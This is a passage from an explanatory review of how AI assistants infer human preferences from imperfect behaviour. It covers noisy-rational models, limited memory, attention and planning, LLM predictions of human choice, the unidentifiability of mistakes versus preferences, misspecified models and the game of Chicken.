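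These results show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but not that it works on people. Every user was simulated, and the filter used the same memory model that generated the user's behaviour. It was also given the rules of the maze, and the true forgetting rate was always one of its eleven candidate values. Real forgetting is less uniform. Macrae and MacLeod found that practising some facts can weaken a person's memory of others. The filter would still converge on a forgetting rate for such a person, but it isn't clear what that rate would mean.

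### Silence, reminders and instructions

Zhu and colleagues then gave the estimate to an assistant that knows where the correct exit is and sees what the user does. At each step the assistant chooses whether to stay silent, remind the user of something it saw earlier, or instruct it which way to go. The assistant's reward is the user's reward minus a penalty for helping, which is larger for an instruction than for a reminder. The user always believes a reminder, which restores the lost memory, but follows an instruction only when it is unsure what to do.

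The assistant learned by trial and error when each kind of help was worth the penalty. It rarely interrupted users whose forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower. For rates between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and instructions, often reminding the user just before they had to turn towards one of the exits. For rates of 0.9 and above, it relied more on instructions, because the user would probably forget a reminder at once.

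This mix of help depends on the penalties set for each kind and on how people are assumed to react. If people doubted reminders or resented instructions, a different mix would be best. Zhu and colleagues report which help the assistant chose, but not how much more often users reached the right exit because of it. The assistant also already knew what the user wanted. In a home, a reminder is safer than an instruction when the assistant may have misread the goal, because it gives the person a fact and lets her decide how to use it.

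### Limited attention

A person can also make a mistake because they never noticed something relevant. A driver may skid on ice she didn't see, for example. Banerjee and colleagues model this by supposing that a driver plans with only some of the objects on the road. A driver overtaking on a motorway needs to consider the car ahead and any car in the overtaking lane, but not one parked on the verge, which would take attention without changing the plan.

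In their model, the probability that a driver notices exactly the set of objects C is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually earn by planning as if only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of those objects, which represents the effort of attending to them. The last term represents the driver's bias. For each type of object i, it multiplies nᵢ, the number of objects of that type in C, by λᵢ, which is positive if the driver tends to notice that type and negative if she tends to overlook it. This is the same noisy-rational formula, applied to what the driver notices rather than what she does.

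A simple driving game shows how the effect of a bias can depend on the danger involved. A car that drives onto ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. Hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points. Hitting a parked car loses 100 points and ends the trip, so the driver also misses the 100 points for arriving. Overlooking ice therefore loses about 4 points on average beside a cone and about 80 beside a parked car. A simulated driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice (λ = −10) drove over the patch beside a cone but avoided the one beside parked cars. With a strong bias (λ = −100), it drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars. The likely reason is that the 80-point loss outweighs the moderate bias but not the strong one, while the 4-point loss outweighs neither.

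To infer the biases, the observer finds the values of λ that make the driver's actions most probable, summing over every set of objects the driver might have noticed. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 trips each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less accurately. Parked cars are so dangerous in this game that even a driver inclined to overlook them usually notices them, so the bias rarely affects the driver's actions. This is a problem for safety systems, because the biases that could do the most harm may be the hardest to detect in ordinary driving.

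They also tested whether a method that ignores attention could explain the same behaviour. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 trips by a driver that tended to overlook ice, and allowed it to assume random errors and an imaginary reward for driving on ice. In this case, even the best-fitting version reproduced the behaviour poorly. It was noisier than the real driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and used only one of two ice patches that the real driver had used about equally.

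In the largest test, Banerjee and colleagues put 215 simulated drivers into ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless-car company, and recovered each driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. Each simulated driver noticed exactly one other vehicle and never shifted attention during a trip. The method also needed the drivers' goals and the list of possible biases as inputs. It is not yet ready for judging how attentive a real driver is.

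### Limited planning

Someone who has noticed everything relevant may still not think far enough ahead. The noisy-rational model handles this badly because its probabilities depend on how good an option is, not on how hard that is to work out. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star in a maze where the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one in a maze where finding the route takes a long search. If the best route is equally long in both mazes, the noisy-rational model gives the orange star the same probability in each.

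They replace the noise with an unknown amount of planning:

P(a) = Σ P(k) × πₖ(a)

Here k is the number of planning steps the agent takes before it stops, P(k) is the probability that it takes that many, and πₖ is the policy it would then follow. The observer infers P(k) from the agent's behaviour. Because an anytime algorithm has an answer ready at each step, a single run to the largest k also produces the policies for all smaller k. The observer therefore doesn't have to plan afresh for every k, which would be slow.

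Jacob and colleagues used a colour game, mazes and chess to compare this model with one that varied a different parameter. In the colour game, one person describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out, and the models' task was to infer which colour the speaker meant. In the mazes and chess, the task was to predict the next move.

| Task | Behaviour | Accuracy of the rival model | Accuracy with inferred planning |
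|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | Human | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | Human | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Human | 43.8% | 44.2% |

In the first three rows, the competing model is noisy-rational. For chess, the competing model is a stronger one that varies how much players rely on habitual moves rather than on what their search finds.

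The large advantage in the mazes is weak evidence about people, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the winning model assumes. On human data, the gains are tiny or absent. The estimates of how much people planned are more informative. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for each move, as expected if they measure real thinking. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to name colours literally, without considering how a listener might misunderstand them. A helper could use such an estimate even if it barely improved predictions, for instance by giving hints only on problems beyond a person's usual planning depth.

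### Plans that change as temptation gets closer

Some people plan far enough ahead and then don't follow the plan. A common explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. One version is

value now = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose someone leaves home for a café five minutes away, where a healthy lunch is worth 12. A doughnut shop three minutes along the same road sells doughnuts worth 6. She discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the delay in minutes. At home, lunch is worth 12 / 6 = 2 and a doughnut 6 / 4 = 1.5, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch, still two minutes away, is worth 12 / 3 = 4, so she buys the doughnut.

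A person who doesn't foresee this will keep planning healthy lunches but eating doughnuts. One who does may take a back street that adds a minute, because from home the delayed lunch is worth 12 / 7 ≈ 1.7, still more than the doughnut. An observer with a noisy-rational model will see the detour as a small navigation error. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can see it as a way of avoiding temptation and infer that she wants the lunch.

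In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues added this kind of time inconsistency, along with false beliefs, to inverse planning. To test the model, they showed people the same choices they had given it and asked for explanations. Like the model, people explained some choices by temptation or ignorance instead of assuming that everyone had done what they wanted most. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret one another, but it is weaker evidence that the model would correctly predict what a particular person will do.

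People with different limitations need different kinds of help. A reminder suits a forgetful person, and a warning suits an inattentive one. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead may need a hint at the start, while someone who gives in to temptation may prefer a route that avoids it. A model with a single β would represent all four people as equally careless and provide no basis for choosing between these kinds of help.

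### Predictors learned from behaviour

All of these models begin with a theory about a particular limit. A designer can instead train a system to predict what people will do next from a large record of human behaviour, mistakes included. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on Centaur, the data cover more than 10 million individual trials by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Centaur predicted behaviour better than every specialised model its makers compared it with.

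Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a whole session. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that each of Centaur's prompts contains one participant's complete session, so it can base each prediction on what that person actually did up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur when it had to continue from its own choices. In a task where the better option changes partway through, people adapt, but Centaur tended to repeat the same choice indefinitely.

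Accuracy at predicting a person's next action is poor evidence that a system can stand in for that person in a long interaction. Suppose people repeat their previous choice on 95% of trials. A program that always predicts a repeat is right 95% of the time, but it will never switch if it has to make the choices itself.

*Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This may not matter for an agent that only has to keep out of people's way. A delivery robot that correctly predicts that someone will step left can step right without knowing why. An assistant robot needs to know more, because it could correctly predict that someone will walk to the far shop again and still not know whether to mention that the near one is open. It could run the predictor again with that news added to the description, but the new prediction would be reliable only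 if the predictor had learned how people react to such news.

Learned predictors can also help researchers build explicit models. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from experiments that each used Centaur to simulate 25 participants. The theories were then tested against ten human experiments that had not been used to develop them, and the paper reports that theories found this way can carry over to people. This makes Centaur useful as an inexpensive source of ideas that still need to be tested on real people.

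### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Many designers will ask a general-purpose language model what a user is likely to do rather than train a special predictor. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested five such models on choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a data set in which at least 15 people had answered each one.

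When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational, but their correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what humans had done.

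Assuming a lower β would not fix this, because it only makes the modelled choices more random, whereas people also depart from expected value systematically. For example, they tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and to avoid risks when a gain is likely.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite inference, from choices to preferences. Choosing a sweet over two others is stronger evidence of liking it than taking the only one available. People and models ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Earlier research had found that people interpret one another's choices as if they were almost perfectly rational, and the models' inferences seem to rest on the same assumption. So a language model can seem to people to be a good judge of others and still predict their behaviour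 badly. Designers should compare its predictions with what people do, not ask raters whether the predictions sound plausible.

Liu and colleagues ran their inference experiments in the spring of 2024, on five models that are now old. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) ran a more recent test, on *status quo bias*, the tendency to stay with whatever one already has. About 1,100 people talked to a chatbot and then made a decision. In one scenario, 70% chose a job at College A if they already worked there, compared with 53% if they worked at College B. Pilli and Nallur then had four models predict each person's decision from the earlier conversation and details such as age and country.

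GPT-4.1 did best, matching up to 68.5% of individual decisions. It seems to have made little use of people's replies, though, because its score dropped only slightly when the researchers replaced them with random text. It also exaggerated people's bias, the opposite of the error that Liu and colleagues had found. In the college scenario, the bias measured 0.46 among people and 2.78 among GPT-4.1's simulated participants, on a scale whose maximum, 3.14, means that everybody stays put. Part of the exaggeration may come from the settings, which removed random variation from the model's answers.

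Pilli and Nallur scored four models on how often a bias in the simulated group matched one in the human group. Given a minimal instruction to act as a study participant, the newer GPT-5 scored 0 and the other three models scored 1.0. GPT-5's score does not show whether it simulated people as too rational or gave them the wrong biases. Telling the models to be irrational didn't solve the problem, because all four then produced a strong bias in an investment scenario in which people had shown none.

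Other evidence concerns the choices models make for themselves. This is relevant because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was almost as rational when it chose as if it were a participant (0.90) as when it predicted other people (0.94). *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models still maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that, among models about as old as GPT-4o, the larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

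Current models are not rational in every respect. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the description presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade instead of a routine errand. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. People are swayed in the same direction, but the similarity was partly superficial. A treat should make a buyer care less about price and more about quality, and only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes.

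None of these newer experiments repeats the gamble test on a current model, so it remains uncertain whether today's models still overestimate people's rationality on that test. Models can also err in the opposite direction, as GPT-4.1 did when it greatly exaggerated a bias that people have only mildly. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions. A designer who wants to use a language model to predict users should first measure its errors on real decisions of the same kind, and measure them again whenever the model changes.

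## Why behaviour alone does not separate mistakes from preferences

A robot could predict every choice its user makes and still be wrong about what she wants. The earlier calculation for the five walks to the far shop ignored the possibility that she likes that shop better. Suppose the far shop is worth 1 more to her than the near one. With β = 2, she then walks there 88% of the time, just as she would if she preferred the near shop but believed it was shut.

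If the observer starts by giving slips a 90% chance and the other two explanations 5% each, the five walks almost rule out slips and leave the others at about 50% each. If it starts with the liking twice as probable as the false belief, it ends with about two thirds on the liking and one third on the false belief. Another thousand walks would not change that ratio, because both explanations predict every walk equally well.

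### Any preference fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number for how much she wants each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, the function that turns her preferences into behaviour, including all her errors. Her policy π is the planner applied to the reward:

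π = p(R)

In the shop example, a planner with a false belief applied to a preference for the near shop gives the same policy as an accurate planner applied to a preference for the far one. More generally, the theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy, which proves the theorem.

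Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, cannot separate her mistakes from her preferences. More familiar ambiguities are either harmless or can be resolved with more data. Doubling all of her rewards changes neither what she does nor what she prefers, so an observer can ignore it. Two different rewards may make the same route best in one town, but an observer who knows that she plans perfectly can tell them apart by watching her in other towns. If the observer doesn't know how she plans, watching her in more towns is never enough to tell them apart.

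Three of the pairs that fit any behaviour are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and walks by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to take exactly the steps she takes |
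| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates every step and always picks what she hates most |

A robot that wants to help such a person can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Its *regret* is the difference between what the best policy would have earned under her true reward and what the robot's policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

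For any policy the robot follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives that policy at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It holds because if a reward function R fits the behaviour, so does its opposite, −R. Suppose the best policy earns 1 under R and the worst earns −1. If R is right, a robot whose policy earns 0.4 has a regret of 0.6, the difference between its reward and the best possible. If −R is right, the same policy earns −0.4 and has a regret of 1.4. The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

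This worst case arises when the robot rules nothing out. The inverse-planning methods described earlier avoid it by fixing most of the planner in advance. They assume a value of β, a short list of possible false beliefs or a particular way of forgetting. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary, however much behaviour the robot observes.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

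When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this approach fails to separate an agent's mistakes from its preferences. They measure an object's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A program for the pair becomes a program for the behaviour as soon as someone adds the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward".
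2. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, because each adds only a short instruction to it, such as "give 1 for this action". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. A pair that matches human judgement is probably more complex, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible planner would have to include that difference.

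Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also fails to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. If we negate the reward and change the planner to pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The new planner and reward together are only a few characters longer than the originals.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these claims semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed length, but the designer can make that length as large as they like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. For these languages, they prove that the degenerate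 pairs are among the simplest and that the opposite reward is about as simple as the original. Defining "reasonable" in general is an old open problem.

Step 3 remains a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of "matches human judgement", which would nearly solve the original problem. But the argument doesn't depend much on step 3. By step 1, the sensible pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones, so simplicity can't reliably single it out.

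The obvious repairs don't work either. If the complexity measure includes running time, the pair with zero reward is still about as simple as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows mixtures of them, such as one that describes a person as walking by reflex on some streets and loving every step on others.

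### Distorted feedback looks like a different world

This argument allows arbitrarily strange planners, so it leaves open whether an observer who knew how people learn and choose could separate mistakes from preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even this observer can fail.

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as places to have lunch, each with its own unknown success rate. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which means she draws one plausible success rate for each option at random from her beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The observer knows that she learns and chooses this way, but sees only her choices, not their outcomes.

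Now suppose she misperceives some results. She recognises a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, suppose two places have true success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and she perceives 90% of successes and 20% of failures as successes. The rates she perceives are then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

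An unbiased user in a town where the true rates are 0.76 and 0.55 would behave exactly the same way. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they make their first choice with the same probabilities. Whichever place they choose, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so their updated beliefs follow the same distribution, and so does every later choice. An observer who initially assigns a 50% probability to the user being biased will therefore stay at 50%, however many lunches they observe.

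In this example the distortion is fairly harmless, because she still prefers the better place and only underestimates its advantage as 0.21 instead of 0.3. If she recognised only 30% of successes and mistook 80% of failures for successes, the perceived rates would be 0.40 for the better place and 0.55 for the worse one. She would come to prefer the worse place, and an assistant that learned from her choices would keep sending her there.

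The result depends on the observer not knowing the outcomes. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who also saw the true outcomes soon told the two kinds of user apart. An assistant that can check the quality of the options itself is therefore in a better position than one that learns only from clicks.

### The confirmation trap

The distortion in that example is the same whatever the user believes. Confirmation bias is different, because people discount evidence more when it contradicts something they are sure of. Biechy and colleagues model this by limiting the chance that a user recognises a failure:

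P(recognises a failure) ≤ C(1 − m)^p

Here m is the success rate she expects, C sets how much she can notice, and p (greater than 1) sets how quickly her attention to failures falls as her confidence grows. In one simulation with C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expected a success rate of 0.5 recognised 25% of failures, while one who expected 0.9 recognised 1%.

Each failure that a biased user mistakes for a success makes her more confident, and her confidence makes her miss more failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that she has some chance of settling on a worse option at once and never leaving it, unless her starting beliefs give too much probability to another option being nearly perfect. They call this a *confirmation trap*. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs would lose less and less per choice as she learned.

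In the simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got trapped on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. Measured against always making the best choice, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by round 1,000. These results partly reflect the users' starting beliefs, which were a 67% success rate for the option that trapped them and 25% for each of the others. The simulation therefore shows that first impressions can lead to large losses, but not how often real people fall into such traps.

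### Revealing the bias with forced failures

The trap also suggests a test in which the observer picks an option the user trusts, makes it fail several times in a row, and watches whether she still chooses it. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias sees the failures as successes and keeps choosing it.

Suppose the user is as confident in the option as she would be after seeing five successes and one failure, so she expects it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has the equivalent of 5 successes and 17 failures and expects a success rate of 23%. A user who mistakes every failure for a success has the equivalent of 21 successes and 1 failure and expects 95%. If she expects the best alternative to succeed a little over a third of the time, her next choice will usually show whether she has this bias.

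Biechy and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the observer forces the user to choose the option and makes it fail. In the other, the user chooses freely, and the option fails whenever she picks it.

| Failures the biased user notices at first | Version | Rounds until the test is 95% accurate | Failures an unbiased user suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% (C = 0.01) | Forced choice | 16 | 16 |
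| Under 0.1% (C = 0.01) | Free choice | 27 | 10 |
| 8% (C = 3) | Forced choice | 18 | 18 |
| 8% (C = 3) | Free choice | 34 | 10 |
| 11% (C = 4) | Forced choice | 24 | 24 |
| 11% (C = 4) | Free choice | Not within 600 | – |

Free choice spares unbiased users some failures because they soon go elsewhere. But the free-choice version did not reliably detect a user who at first notices only one failure in nine. She is still badly biased, so this version works only when the bias is even more severe.

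The test can also fail when the distortion doesn't depend on belief. If the user recognises every failure but overlooks some successes (v = 0), forced failures look the same to her as to an unbiased user, so the two still behave identically. If she mistakes some failures for successes (v above 0), forced failures do make their behaviour differ. Biechy and colleagues leave open how many forced failures this would take, and whether an observer could detect a belief-dependent bias just by watching.

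The small language model Qwen3-4B did no better than chance at telling biased users from unbiased ones when given only their choices. With added information about which failures were forced, it classified at most 68% of users correctly, although its confidence scores ranked biased users above unbiased ones up to 92% of the time. The model also showed some of the bias itself. When its instructions described an option with a good track record, it reported up to 35% of that option's failures as successes.

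Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would annoy most people enough to make them leave. They say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that any real test needs the user's consent, low stakes and evidence the user can check. Detecting a bias also does not correct it, and the test may harm users without the bias most.

The test also assumes that the user wants only success. Someone who goes to the far shop because they enjoy the walk would keep going after 16 days without bread, and the observer would wrongly diagnose confirmation bias. Interventions can separate explanations that observation alone can't, but only explanations the observer has thought to include.

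### What a wrong model costs

An observer has a *misspecified model* when its assumptions about behaviour do not include the way the person really behaves. Suppose a person prefers the nearer of two shops but thinks it is shut, so she walks to the far one. A robot starts by giving each shop a 50% chance of being the one she prefers, and its model allows only for random slips, with β = 2. After five such walks, the robot gives a probability of about 0.005% that she prefers the near shop, so watching her has made its estimate less accurate.

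In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how well a robot could infer people's rewards from biased behaviour. They simulated the people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which is needed to score the robot's inference. To make the simulated people short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses and so on, they changed one part at a time of the equation that defines optimal planning. Treating a systematically biased person as noisy-rational, meaning rational apart from random errors, was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random errors.

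They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than perfect behaviour. For every bias they tried except the one modelled on loss aversion, there were some settings at which a robot with the correct model learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. In one example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side only if she likes speed.

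Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect chooser takes the better option every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A noisy-rational chooser with β = 0.5 takes it 62% of the time when the difference is 1 and 82% when it is 3, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers it. The experiments used tiny artificial environments and are now mainly of historical interest, but this explanation doesn't depend on the size of the environment. Errors are informative in this way only if the model of the bias is correct, and getting that model right is the hard part.

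*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to how much a slightly wrong model matters. The pessimistic answer is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, her behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model's predictions and still lead the observer to infer a very wrong reward. The proof changes her probabilities only at the exact actions the observer recorded, which is an unlikely pattern for human error.

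The optimistic result adds an assumption of smoothness called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes her more likely to choose vanilla. In that case

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the model's error is the average divergence between its predictions and the person's real choice probabilities. Halving the model's error halves the bound. If c is tiny, however, the bound is too loose to be useful, and Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails. In their experiments with simulated and human players, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

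Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a model of an agent's choices still let an observer with unlimited data infer the right preferences. Some errors do if the model assumes noisily rational choices, but none do if it assumes perfect choices.

| What the noisy-rational model gets wrong | What the observer can still infer |
|---|---|
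| The value of β | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of errors, if the best action is still the most frequent in every situation | The best policies, but not necessarily the ranking of the rest |
| How steeply the person discounts the future | Not even the best policies, in general |
| What the person believes her actions will lead to | Not even the best policies, in general |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. If someone picks the better option 88% of the time, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers a reward difference of 1 and one who assumes β = 0.5 infers a difference of 4, but they agree on which option is better. The last row, which covers the walker who thinks the near shop is shut, shows that false beliefs are among the most harmful errors for an observer to ignore.

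A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that the errors in the last two rows can be large however small the observer's mistake. Suppose an observer assumes that a person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Adding a reward of 4,500 for entering a café and a penalty of 5,000 for leaving it one step later would then have no effect on behaviour, since 4,500 − 0.9 × 5,000 = 0, so the observer can't rule out that the person's reward function includes them. If the true factor is 0.901, these terms add −5 to the value of each visit, which may outweigh everything the person really cares about.

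The café example also shows a limit of the theorem. An observer who ruled out such bizarre rewards would be safer. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the worst cases, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. A reward function that favours the near shop by 0.01 is numerically almost equal to one that favours the far shop by 0.01, yet they lead an agent to different shops. This is a good reason not to rely on the optimistic bound alone. But Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst reward that the mathematics allows, and don't show how often an observer would infer it. For a designer, the kind of mistake seems to matter more than its size. A rough guess at β may be good enough, but a model that ignores a false belief may not be.

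### Stating the assumptions

Since the missing assumptions can't come from observation, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that designers state them. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. People must already share many of these assumptions, or they would not agree as often as they do about what others want.

People don't always agree on how to explain behaviour or which choice is rational. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. A designer may still choose a bad assumption about these questions, but writing it down lets others see it and object.

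Looking inside the agent can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and judge her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge her chances by his confidence. Both procedures lead to the same action, but someone who could read her program might tell them apart. This only works if the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean. It may be feasible for a BDI agent with clearly named beliefs and desires, but nobody can yet read a person's brain in that way.

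### Learning the planner

Another approach is to learn the planner from examples. If the observer knows what a person wants in some tasks, it can learn how she turns wants into actions, then use that to infer what she wants in other tasks. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They also tried a version without known rewards, which started from a noisy-rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also report that the approach has significant practical problems.

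Known rewards get around the theorem because they fix the reward half of the planner-reward pair. But they are hard to obtain for people, as Chan and colleagues' reason for using simulations suggests. An experimenter can pay people to reach a target and assume that they want the money. The observer must also assume that the same planner applies outside the experiment, but someone who thinks hard in a paid experiment may shop for bread with little thought.

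### Telling people something true

A robot that can talk to the walker could apply Gilboa's test by telling her that the near shop is open. If the false belief explains her walks, she should now go to the near shop 88% of the time. If she likes the far shop, she should keep going there 88% of the time. Assuming the two explanations start out equally likely, seeing her walk to the far shop on two more days would raise the probability that she likes it from 50% to 98%. The other test needed 16 staged failures to do the same.

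In principle, the theorem applies here too. Her response to the news is part of her policy, and some odd preference fits it, such as wanting to visit the far shop only until somebody mentions the near one. Treating a switch as a corrected mistake assumes that the news changed her beliefs but not what she wants. This is a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than assuming that she never makes mistakes. Even if she was mistaken, she might keep walking to the far shop because she doesn't believe the robot, or for a while out of habit.

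Asking her directly what she wants is quicker but not clearly more reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases.

### Watching people learn

Some mistakes disappear with practice, so an observer might learn more by watching someone improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically, using the example of a viewer who is still discovering which films she likes. What the observer can learn depends on how she improves.

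If her average loss per choice, compared with always picking her favourite, shrinks towards zero, the observer can find her favourite by assuming that whatever she chose last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule exceeds her own by at most 1. But the observer can't learn how much she likes anything else. If she always watches thrillers, she may dislike every other kind of film or like every kind equally.

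The observer learns more if she keeps making noisy-rational choices while her estimates of the films approach the truth. The frequencies of her choices then reveal the differences in value:

value(A) − value(B) ≈ ln(frequency of A / frequency of B) / β

If a viewer watches thrillers 88% of the time and comedies 12%, and β is 2, thrillers are worth about 1 unit more to her. The observer learns more from her continuing errors than from perfect choices, as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method becomes accurate over time, but they leave open whether an observer can also meet their conjectured target for predicting the noisy viewer's choice probabilities.

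Both results assume that the person learns. A user in the confirmation trap does not. Her losses continue at the same rate, and her estimate of the bad option moves away from the truth. She looks like someone who tried a few things and settled on a favourite, so an observer using either method would record the effect of the trap as her preference.

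## Choosing actions around fallible partners and opponents

An agent with an accurate model of someone's errors still has to decide how to respond to them. A robot that detects that a user is caught in a confirmation trap might tell her, steer her towards a better option or leave her alone. A salesman who noticed the same error might profit from it.

### Four predictions for one game

Different theories of how other players reason can lead to opposite actions, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each must swerve or go straight. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives each driver the following payoffs.

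| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving earns −p on average and going straight earns 1 − 11p. An agent should therefore go straight only if p is below 10%.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. The game of chicken has three. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and in the third, each goes straight 10% of the time. The equilibrium concept alone does not determine which one the drivers will follow, and if each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

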